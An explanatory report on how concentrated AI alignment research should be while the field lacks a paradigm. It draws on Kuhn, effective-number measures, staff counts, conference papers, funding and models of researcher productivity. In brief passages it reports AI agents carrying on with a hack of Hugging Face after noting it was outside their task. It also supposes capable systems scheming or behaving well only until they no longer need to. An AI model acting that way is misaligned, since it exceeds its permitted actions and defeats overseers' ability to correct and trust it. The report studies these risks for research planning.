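# How Concentrated Should AI Alignment Research Be While It Lacks a Paradigm?

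## What does it mean to call alignment preparadigmatic, and what is research concentration?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend. It also covers future systems more capable than people, whose mistakes might be hard to correct. The concern is older than the field. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Some alignment researchers train language models on human judgements of their answers. Others monitor models in use, examine the computations inside them (interpretability) or develop mathematical theories of how goal-seeking systems behave. Großmann also describes a failure in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging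 Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed the attack as a misalignment incident because agents had noted that it fell outside the intended task but carried on.

An agenda is a line of research with its own view of the problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer. Alignment has many agendas, and researchers often call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that they do not yet share a theory, a method or a test of success that they could use to rank them. Funders and researchers still have to choose among these agendas.

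### Fields before and after a paradigm

The vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was a paradigm for the study of light. Researchers who learned their trade from the same achievement seldom argue about fundamentals. They do what Kuhn called normal science, extending the achievement to new cases and tightening its match with observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the achievement gives them new puzzles, ways of attacking them and a standard for judging the answers.

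Researchers without a paradigm may be just as able as those with one and still make little collective progress. Kuhn wrote that each author on optics before Newton had to rebuild the field from its foundations. Each chose which observations to explain, and wrote as much to argue with other schools as to explain light.

Kuhn's fullest example is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, almost every important experimenter had his own view of what electricity was. One group took attraction, and the charge that comes from rubbing, as the basic phenomena, and treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. Both had trouble explaining conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through some materials, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. The fluid view gave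 several of them the idea of bottling electricity, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. At least two investigators developed it independently in the early 1740s. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked. That success was the best argument for his theory, which other electricians adopted even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

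Within a few decades, electricians stopped attending to every electrical effect, picked out a few and built special equipment to study them. Sometime between 1740 and 1780 they became able to take the foundations of their field for granted, and they increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books for the educated public. The losing schools faded. Jean-Antoine Nollet had once been the most influential electrician in continental Europe, but by Franklin's account he lived to be the last of his school except for one pupil.

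Two details of this history matter for alignment. The winning school pursued a narrow belief that fitted much of the known evidence badly, so allocating support by a poll of electricians in 1735 might well have left it with little. Electricians came to agree after a result that those outside the school could recognise as a success.

### Why researchers apply the label to alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals by what they aim to align, and to what. Under "task reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users want. "Social judiciousness" concerns systems as people actually deploy them, and a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what a future, very capable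 system optimises for, and the danger is that it pursues ends contrary to human interests and escapes human control.

These ideals can conflict. Getting a model to make things up less often helps anyone worried about misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that this also makes the model more competent, and perhaps better at scheming against its overseers, unless specific countermeasures come with it. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects, such as filtering the training data, serve several ideals at once. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often the ideals conflict in practice. But the argument does show that two people can both report progress on "alignment" while each considers the other's result irrelevant or harmful.

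Researchers who agree that takeover is the danger still have to decide which systems to study. Rival schools of electricians could experiment on the same Leyden jar, but the AI systems these researchers fear do not exist yet. As Jha and colleagues point out, they use stand-ins, for instance by asking whether a present-day language model has desirable "preferences". Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to much more capable systems. On the most optimistic view, methods that align today's systems will align later ones too. On the most pessimistic view, success today is no evidence of that, since a sufficiently capable system could behave well until it no longer had to.

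Researchers also disagree about what would count as a solution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Großmann replies that nobody ever will, because human values differ between people, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI itself, which leaves no fixed target. He also cites proofs that, even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify every sufficiently expressive system across unlimited situations, and adds that systems that each behave well alone may still do harm together. The proofs concern worst cases, as he says, so they don't rule out certifying narrower systems for narrower uses. But they do mean that what one researcher considers a finished solution, another may consider one more safeguard in work that never ends.

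A still deeper disagreement is uncertainty about which questions to ask. John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, calls the field "fundamentally confused". In *The Plan*, he explains that this means researchers lack the right frames for thinking about agency or alignment and do not know what the most important questions are.

### Objections to the label

Kuhn later weakened the simple contrast between fields that have a paradigm and fields that do not. In a 1969 postscript he wrote that scientific communities exist at many levels, from all natural scientists down to specialities of perhaps a hundred people, and that a revolution may involve a group of fewer than twenty-five. He also withdrew the suggestion that the early schools had no paradigms, saying instead that each had its own. A mature field has a different sort of paradigm, one that gives researchers puzzles a clever person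 can count on solving. By that standard alignment has many small paradigms and lacks one that the whole field accepts. Parts of it may be further along than the rest. Interpretability researchers, for example, have real networks to examine, while those who study future agents do not yet have the systems they are studying.

Paradigms also come in degrees. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, tried to measure how paradigmatic disciplines are from the words that scientists use. They analysed the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles, a 5 percent random sample from eight disciplines published between 1991 and 2011. They reasoned that a discipline that agrees on its core concentrates its vocabulary on fewer terms, and that fast discovery makes words at the margins come and go quickly. The natural sciences differed consistently from the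 social sciences on both counts, in the direction Kuhn's work suggests, though some disciplines fell outside their usual place in the ranking.

This only partly answers the complaint that Kuhn's scheme rests on a handful of historical cases and little systematic evidence. All eight disciplines were long established by 1991, so word counts from them cannot test whether young fields mature when one achievement wins over the rival schools. Evans and colleagues recount that earlier measurements mostly went badly. An index of how fast citations go out of date turned out to track the growth of the literature. In 1983 the sociologist Stephen Cole found agreement on the knowledge in undergraduate textbooks, but at the research frontier he found few differences between disciplines at the "hard" and "soft" ends of the scale. If physicists at the frontier disagree about as much as sociologists do, then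 disagreement is weak evidence that a field is immature. Alignment lacks the settled textbook core behind the frontier.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Kuhn held that agreement lets researchers move fast. Randall Collins, the sociologist whose 1994 account Evans and colleagues follow, held that fast discovery also produces agreement, because scientists with new instruments would rather pursue new results than contest old ones. If Collins is right, consolidation, a deliberate shift of people and money from many agendas to one or a few, may not give researchers the speed that goes with agreement in chemistry.

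Another objection is that alignment is more like engineering than like the study of light. Its purpose is to produce an AI system that people can safely use. When Kuhn described how a first paradigm turns a group into a profession, he set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because those fields exist to serve an outside need. The Apollo programme needed many specialities, each with its own standards, whose products had to work together, but it did not need one theory for all of them. On this view, alignment researchers agree well enough about their goals but lack the means to achieve them. That is plausible among people who all want to avoid an AI takeover, but it is false across the three ideals that Jha and colleagues describe, where the disagreement is partly about what the finished system should do.

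The prefix "pre" also implies that a paradigm will come, which is not guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Kuhn's account of immature science became popular with new disciplines seeking legitimacy and funding, which could present their internal disputes as a normal early stage. Kuhn himself thought some social sciences could never sustain long periods of normal science, partly because the societies they study keep changing and so keep needing new interpretations. Alignment may have the same difficulty, since companies replace the AI systems it studies every few months and, if Großmann is right, the human values that define success change too. The word can still describe the present without predicting a paradigm. Alignment researchers do not currently share a problem, a set of systems to study or a standard of success.

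### Concentration at three levels

Research concentration is the degree to which a field's people and money are in few places. How concentrated a field is depends on whether one counts teams, agendas or paradigms. A team is a group of people who work together under common direction, and many teams may work on the same agenda. Several agendas may share a paradigm, or a candidate for one, which is a set of assumptions they would all have to give up if it proved wrong.

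A field can be diverse at one of these levels and concentrated at another. Nearly every early electrician had a different theory, but all the theories derived in part from the mechanical philosophy of the day, which explained nature by particles in motion. Alignment could be in a similar position. Suppose several hundred researchers run small projects with different models and methods, but all assume that dangerous future systems will resemble today's language models. If that assumption is false, the projects will fail together, which is called correlated failure. Jha and colleagues describe a possible example of such an assumption in research on takeover, much of which treats preferences as an adequate picture of what a system optimises for. Conversely, a field with only two large teams can still have diverse assumptions if the teams start from incompatible premises.

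To compare such cases one needs a number, and a plain count of agendas misleads, because an agenda with two people counts as much as one with two hundred. The effective number of agendas corrects for size. Write each agenda's share of total effort as a fraction *s*, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the result:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²)

If three agendas hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the effort, the squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, and 1 / 0.38 is about 2.6. Three equal agendas would give exactly 3. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two units of effort, drawn at random with replacement, belong to the same agenda. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

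The formula also works for teams and paradigms. For example, an imaginary field might have 100 researchers in teams of five, working on the three agendas above, where the two larger agendas share the same basic assumptions.

| Level | How the 100 researchers divide | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 20 teams of 5 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Agenda | 50, 30 and 20 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
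| Paradigm | 80 and 20 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

A funder who looked at the teams would think this field very diverse, even though nearly all of their work could fail for the same reason.

The effective number depends on how the observer draws the boundaries between agendas. If the observer decides that the largest agenda is really two agendas of 25 percent each, the number rises from 2.6 to 3.9 although nobody's work has changed. Researchers who dispute what the problem is will also dispute these boundaries, so anyone who reports a figure needs to explain how they drew them. Very small agendas barely affect the result. A new one that takes 1 percent of the effort, in proportion from the other three, raises the number from 2.63 to 2.68. This small change is right for a measure of where effort goes, but the effective number doesn't measure how valuable the new agenda might be.

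### Who decides

Nobody sets these numbers for the whole field. Funders divide grants among agendas and can favour proposals that share, or reject, particular assumptions. AI laboratories assign their own staff and computing power, and decide which outsiders may study their models. Training programmes pick mentors, and newcomers often start out on their mentor's agenda. Individual researchers choose whether to join an agenda that already has colleagues and tools or start one without them. Each knows only part of what the others are doing, and a field can end up concentrated without anyone intending it.

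They have to decide, separately or together, how many agendas to keep going while there is no standard for ranking them, how many people to put on each, and what evidence would justify moving most of the effort to one.

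## How concentrated is alignment research today?

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers. The best recent figures come from a list of organisations, a survey of agendas and a classification of conference papers, and they differ on the size and shape of the field.

### Two counts of people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists the 67 active organisations McAleese could find that do technical AI safety research, which includes alignment and some neighbouring work such as AI security. He estimated their combined staff at 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs), about twice his 2022 estimate of 300. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its staff numbers.

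About three quarters of these organisations have ten or fewer FTEs. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40. The formula from the previous section gives an effective number of about 31 organisations.

McAleese also placed each organisation in one of 17 categories, and the effective number of categories is only 5.3. That figure is probably too low, for two reasons. The largest category, "Misc technical AI safety research", has 190 FTEs and holds the organisations that did not fit elsewhere. If each of its 15 organisations had its own agenda, the effective number would be 9.9. And because each organisation has only one category, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company has safety teams working on many other problems.

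Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* groups research by agenda instead of by organisation. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025. They used a language model to pre-sort the links, then went through the results by hand and sorted about 800 into some 70 agendas. They spent only about two hours on each entry, but asked 50 researchers to check the parts those researchers knew best. In *Methodology*, they explain that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

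Arb Research gives a rough range of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most research agendas. By far the largest is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs during or after training until it behaves as intended. Arb Research puts it at over 500 FTEs "in some sense", mostly in the teams that prepare models for release at AI companies. Reverse engineering of neural networks has 100 to 200. Safeguards around deployed models, tests of dangerous capabilities and deliberate attacks on models have at least 100 each. Of the 64 entries with an estimate, 18 have ten FTEs or fewer, including an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents (3) and a study of how human social instincts work, in case they could be adapted for AI (1 to 5).

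The ranges add up to between about 1,640 and 3,370 FTEs, which overstates the headcount because Arb Research lists the same people under several agendas.

### Why the two totals conflict

The two counts can't both be right if they use the same definition. If more than 500 of McAleese's 604 FTEs worked on iterative alignment, about 100 would remain for everything else, but he counts 122 on interpretability alone and another 100 on evaluations, which test what models can do and tend to do.

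The two estimates differ mostly in how they count staff at AI companies. McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 FTEs, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. He told a reader who found these figures surprisingly small that he counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from what the companies publish. He said he could be missing many staff who work on safety some of the time. Arb Research counts people whose job is to make commercial models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. That work is alignment under the ideal that Jha and colleagues call task reliability, but researchers dispute whether it counts as work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

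Leaving out iterative alignment matters more than any other omission because it changes how concentrated the field looks as well as its size. Using the low end of each of Arb Research's ranges, the effective number of agendas is about 9 with iterative alignment and about 22 without it. Using the high ends, it is about 24 and 36. These figures are crude, since 500 is a floor and the ranges overlap, but in both cases the field is more concentrated with iterative alignment included. Counting the training teams as alignment researchers therefore makes the field look like it has one dominant agenda rather than dozens of small ones.

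Academics are the next largest gap. McAleese lists around 15 university groups, but the conference papers described below suggest that many more academics now publish on safety. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* at the Effective Altruism Forum thought that dozens of organisations were missing too. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised all his estimates for past years upward since 2022, and inferred that the current figure was too low by 50 to 100 percent. If so, the true total would be about 900 to 1,200. But McAleese had also changed his model, which weakens the inference. The earlier version assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily, while the newer one assumes that it has had its present staff since it was founded, which puts 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010. The same assumption probably makes his estimate of staff growth,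 21 percent a year, too low.

Arb Research's survey used only public information, and nobody knows how much unpublished work it misses. The reviewers admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the kind a person can already write a paper about. The survey probably undercounts the safety research that companies keep private and the work of people developing new theories, who may write very little for years.

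### What conference papers show

Counting papers provides a check that doesn't require guessing who works where. A 2026 project used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety papers and assigned each to one of 17 subdomains. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

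| Subdomain | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failure) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people struggle to check) | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven others together | 267 | 11% |

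The 17 paper counts total 2,328. Dividing the square of that total (5,419,584) by the sum of the squared counts (888,198) gives an effective number of about 6.1 subdomains.

Redrawing the categories changes the figure, as it did for the imaginary field in the previous section. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all concern attacks on models and defences against them, so they could reasonably count as one area. Interpretability is a single subdomain here, but Arb Research divides it into 14 entries.

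| How the 2,328 papers are grouped | Categories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Original subdomains | 17 | 6.1 |
| Merge adversarial robustness with red-teaming | 16 | 5.1 |
| Merge safeguards with them as well | 15 | 4.2 |
| Keep the original subdomains but split interpretability into 2 equal parts | 18 | 8.1 |
| Split interpretability into 14 equal parts instead | 30 | 11.1 |

The last row is an upper limit for a 14-way split, since real parts would differ in size. Even so, the same papers can give an effective number anywhere from about 4 to 11. The similarity between the 6.1 from papers and the 5.3 from McAleese's staff list therefore does not show that the two agree. Both lists have 17 categories, but the categories are different.

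Comparisons over time are more reliable if the categories stay fixed. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and scheming (an AI system hiding its aims from its overseers) grew from almost nothing. Researchers move between areas within a few years, at least in the work they submit to conferences.

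Some agendas hardly appear in the conference count. The classifier found nine papers on control (ways to get useful work safely out of an AI system that may be trying to sabotage it) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it). Yet Arb Research lists 22 outputs under control for a single year, including the written safety arguments that go with it, and estimates that 5 to 50 people work on it. Control researchers often publish in preprints, reports and blog posts, which that count leaves out. The count may also understate some agendas because each paper gets only one label. A study of a model trained to deceive could be counted under scheming instead of model organisms.

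The conference papers also show that much safety research happens outside the organisations that specialise in it. A second search of the full texts, for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, found at least one in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers. The share with a link fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, and some of the papers concern narrow problems with little bearing on severe risk, but neither flaw is large enough to reverse the decline. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, much faster than the growth of about 20 percent a year that both McAleese and Arb Research report for the field.

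If most of the new authors are academics, including them would probably add to the count in areas that already lead, such as interpretability, training methods and attacks on models. Academics can do this work on publicly available models, get it through peer review and use it in an ordinary machine-learning career.

These counts don't measure concentration by paradigm, but Arb Research's notes give some idea of it. The reviewers list the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that language models might scale to general intelligence, that progress will be smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that deceiving people is hard for a model without practice. If several of these turn out false, more than 500 people's work could lose much of its value at once. Many other agendas also depend on the first assumption because they study language models.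 The eight theory entries with staff estimates, some of which don't depend on language models, add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, or about 1 to 2 percent of the summed staff. Arb Research gives no figure for agent foundations, the broader theory of goal-directed systems.

### Where new money is going

These staff counts are for 2025. Grants made since then are large enough to change the counts, though a grant that concentrates researchers in one organisation can still spread them across more agendas.

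The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund independent research. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the fund exceeds £27 million, including $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) from OpenAI. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so the fund can support at least 27 and possibly hundreds. They cover fields including computational complexity, economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI argues that companies have an advantage in work that needs their own models and computing power, and that others should do research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working. It also promised not to influence which projects are selected.

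This fund should raise the effective number of teams, because it adds many small ones. It may also add candidate paradigms, since a cryptographer need not assume that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. Its effect on the number of agendas depends on whether the projects last, because a grant of £50,000 pays for a few months of one person's time, and a funded project may not become a group with a shared method.

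Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base grant alone is three times the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Resolution plans to gather theorists and experimenters in teams that work closely together across several research areas, partly because it thinks AI systems can now help with theory. It will also give a small part of the money to researchers elsewhere.

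The grant puts more of the field's money under one management, but it may spread effort more evenly across agendas. Arb Research estimates that theorists are a tiny share of the field's staff, so a well-funded organisation that hires theorists moves effort towards areas with few people. If Resolution hires its theorists from existing small groups, though, those groups could shrink or close, and the field would have fewer independent views of the problem.

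In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany put even more money into one agenda. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports C$300 million for LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system intended to monitor and restrain AI agents without having goals of its own. Arb Research had estimated that the agenda had 1 to 10 FTEs. Much of the new money will go on computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin, so the number of researchers won't grow in proportion to the funding. Even so, an agenda that barely affected any concentration index in 2025 could become one of the largest outside the AI companies.

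Other recent grants are spread more thinly:

- Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start organisations working on problems "that no one owns". The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* gives the sizes as up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.
- The same post announces a Mathematical AI Safety Institute under Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal. It hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to reach 30 to 100 by that September.
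- NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes Sampura Research, a new non-profit with $6.5 million raised and another $4.2 million pledged. It wants to combine human reviewers with AI ones to catch misbehaving models.
- Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's own model-training service. The grants are for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. They will add teams but few new assumptions, because everyone who takes part will be studying the same kind of model.

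If the mathematics institute meets its lower target of 30 mathematicians for 2027, it would have more people than any single theory agenda in Arb Research's survey. Hiring often falls behind schedule, and mathematicians new to the subject will need time to find useful problems.

Funding for work outside the companies is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving appears under its old name in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference safety papers. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and it paid for Arb Research's survey. It also funds Redwood Research, the best-known group working on control. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant.

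One funder can still support a diverse field. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of agendas as different as removing dangerous knowledge from models, formal safety guarantees and the mathematical theory of agents. But if Coefficient Giving changes its mind about what is promising, or loses money, several of these agendas could shrink in the same year, regardless of their scientific assumptions.

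The funders' wealth is tied to the companies whose systems they hope to make safe. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of safety money was waiting on stock-market listings by AI companies. Anthropic had gone public by that November, when Chen published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). Chen asks how much safety funding would survive if the leading companies lost about 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest individual donors, also have much of their money in AI. One person he consulted suggested that such a loss of funding might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI crashed.

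## Do more researchers on one agenda finish it sooner?

Most of the new grants will pay for more researchers. How much sooner they finish depends on whether they can divide the work and how much of it has to wait for earlier steps.

### Why alignment researchers may not stack

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. Soares saw that whenever someone able to lead research joined the field, that person pursued their own vision. He tried to get such people to lead in one direction and failed.

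One reader who partly agreed offered an explanation. The range of possible approaches is enormous, and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them through it, which few people have. So each new person who has one probably starts somewhere new.

Soares illustrated this with a toy model that he called crappy. Suppose every leader's vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of work on it. A hundred leaders who start together would then take 30 years, the same as one leader, so the extra visions save no time.

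The model depends on the distinction between parallel work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, where each step must wait for the one before. In another example, from Soares, aligning an AI system takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, and the other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years however many people help. Twenty people would need 50 years. Forty would need 25, with four on the serial pieces and 36 on the rest. Four hundred would also need 25 years.

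He thinks theoretical work is the most serial. As he reads the history of mathematics and physics, researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts, which are replaced only when a younger generation knows the technical tools well enough to do it. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, adding many researchers in the last five years before dangerous AI will not be enough. Studying how current AI systems behave is much more parallel, because many people can make observations at once.

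Several readers objected to Soares's evidence. One pointed out that his examples of serial work all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers have sped up enormously in wartime by adding people. A defender answered that engineers can divide the work once somebody knows what to build, and that alignment researchers don't know that yet. This answer is stronger for theories of future agents than for interpretability, which several groups were already working on in 2023.

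Soares's evidence also has a selection problem, because he was looking at people with visions of their own, which leaves out those who joined another researcher's agenda. His failed attempts are good evidence that research leaders resist merging their agendas, but weaker evidence about whether a leader with twenty willing colleagues would go faster. Another reader suspected that when someone works on an idea for years and persuades nobody to join, the idea is sometimes just unproductive.

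### How separate attempts can save time

The toy model assumes that every path takes exactly 30 years. If some paths are shorter than others, more attempts raise the chance that somebody is on a short one.

Suppose each agenda's finishing time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. The chance that an agenda is still unfinished after *t* years is e^(−*t*/30). If *n* agendas are independent, the chance that all of them are still unfinished is the product of *n* such terms, e^(−*nt*/30). The time until the first agenda finishes is therefore also exponentially distributed, with a mean of 30/*n* years, or three years for ten agendas.

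If ten people joined one agenda and pooled their work perfectly, it would go ten times as fast and would also finish in three years on average. In this model, it therefore does no harm that researchers' efforts on one agenda don't add up.

The result depends on the exponential distribution, under which an agenda that has run for 20 years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started yesterday. That suits a search in which each attempt is like buying a lottery ticket, but not a theory that researchers build up in steps.

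A more realistic model combines the two. If every agenda needs *s* years followed by a random time with mean *m*, the first of *n* independent agendas finishes after *s* + *m*/*n* years on average. Alternatively, an agenda may have no fixed minimum but have to pass through three stages in order, like the three cycles Soares describes, each taking a random (exponential) time with a mean of ten years. The table gives the average wait for the first success when one researcher works on each agenda.

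| Independent agendas | Always 30 years | Exponential, mean 30 | 10 fixed years plus a random 20 | Three random stages of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 14 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 10.7 | 6.2 |

With a fixed minimum of ten years, going from one agenda to five saves 16 years, but going from ten to thirty saves only 1.3. Putting the whole team on one agenda could not bring the time below ten years either.

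In the three-stage model, ten people who shared their work perfectly would get through each stage ten times as fast as one person and finish in three years. Ten independent researchers would need almost ten years, because each has to get through the early stages alone. The team can therefore lose a lot to poor coordination and still finish sooner, as long as it works more than about 3.1 times as fast as one person.

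All these figures assume that one person can keep an agenda going, which studies of research groups give some reason to doubt. They also assume that every agenda would eventually succeed and that their outcomes are independent. If there is a 30 percent risk that all agendas fail together, pursuing thirty instead of one doesn't reduce it. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* makes this point more generally. Running several projects at once isn't necessarily wasteful, because nobody knows in advance which will work, but researchers of similar ability who pursue highly correlated projects will often duplicate each other's successes.

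### Better results and useful failures

Extra attempts may also improve the best result the field has by some deadline. One reader simulated heavy-tailed payoffs, where most agendas achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, and found that the expected best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

The best result improves nearly in proportion to the number of attempts only if the distribution of payoffs has a very heavy tail. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, a parameter α sets how quickly large values become rare. For α above 1, the expected best of *n* attempts grows roughly as *n*^(1/α), so ten times as many attempts make the best result about eight times as good if α is 1.1, but only about twice as good if α is 3. If payoffs follow a bell curve, going from 10 attempts to 100 moves the expected best from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations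 above the average. Nobody has measured which of these distributions fits alignment agendas.

The reader who ran the simulation conceded that Soares is still right if each attempt needs a minimum time to succeed. If that minimum is ten years and the deadline is five years away, none of a hundred attempts will succeed in time.

Failed attempts can shorten that minimum for later researchers, but only if people write down what went wrong. A newcomer who can read where ten abandoned agendas got stuck may not have to repeat the early work. Soares's own account of the history of science supports this, since in it later generations learn their craft from flawed frameworks before replacing them.

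Another reader argued that a vision can partly succeed. In this reader's view, any rigorous agenda would make an AI system somewhat safer if developers applied it, so researchers should strengthen the existing agendas and persuade companies to use them. This argument supports joining an existing agenda more strongly than any of the waiting-time models do, because a half-finished agenda has no value in those models.

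### What economists have estimated

Economists often assume that *n* researchers work *n*^λ times as fast as one. Doubling the number of researchers then doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by 68 percent if λ is 0.75 and by 15 percent if λ is 0.2. In the three-stage example, ten pooled researchers beat ten independent ones if λ is above about 0.49.

The exponent comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

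growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss when λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. For example, two researchers may independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printing, or several firms may race for one patent.

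Published estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled earlier estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some publication bias and higher values in studies that measured research by labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of a comparable exponent, ranging from about 0.1 to 0.85.

Jones and Williams inferred a higher figure from the returns that industries earn on research. They multiplied a cautious estimate of that return (30 percent) by research spending as a share of output (2.2 percent), then divided by productivity growth (1.25 percent) to get a lower bound for λ of about 0.5. They distrusted an earlier estimate of 0.2 because it came from patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. Their advice to governments depends heavily on λ. In one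 version of their model, the economy spends slightly too much on research if λ is 0.25, but should spend about two and a half times as much as it does if λ is 1.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2017) assumed a λ of 1 and checked their results with 0.75, noting that economists had no consensus on the value. They measured research by spending, which already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers. They expected λ to be lower for a sudden doubling of research than for gradual growth, and mentioned that networks of researchers might push it above 1.

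λ is hard to estimate because historical data alone can't separate duplicated work from ideas getting harder to find. In their data on computer chips, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If λ is 1, each unit of effort became 18 times less productive because ideas got harder to find. If λ is 0.75, that decline is only about ninefold, and duplication accounts for the rest.

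Recent models of AI research borrow these numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues and acknowledges that λ is hard to separate from β. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 0.4 for software research to derive one parameter and 0.14 to derive the next. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allow any positive value up to 1.

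In an online discussion, one forecaster gave a median estimate of 0.4 for λ, and another replied that this would make 1,000 average researchers only as good as one average researcher working 16 times as fast. The second forecaster found that implausible, but thought 0.4 reasonable for the step from 100 researchers to 1,000, which would make them 2.5 times as fast. They also suspected that the two of them meant different things by λ, since one seemed to include shortages of computing power.

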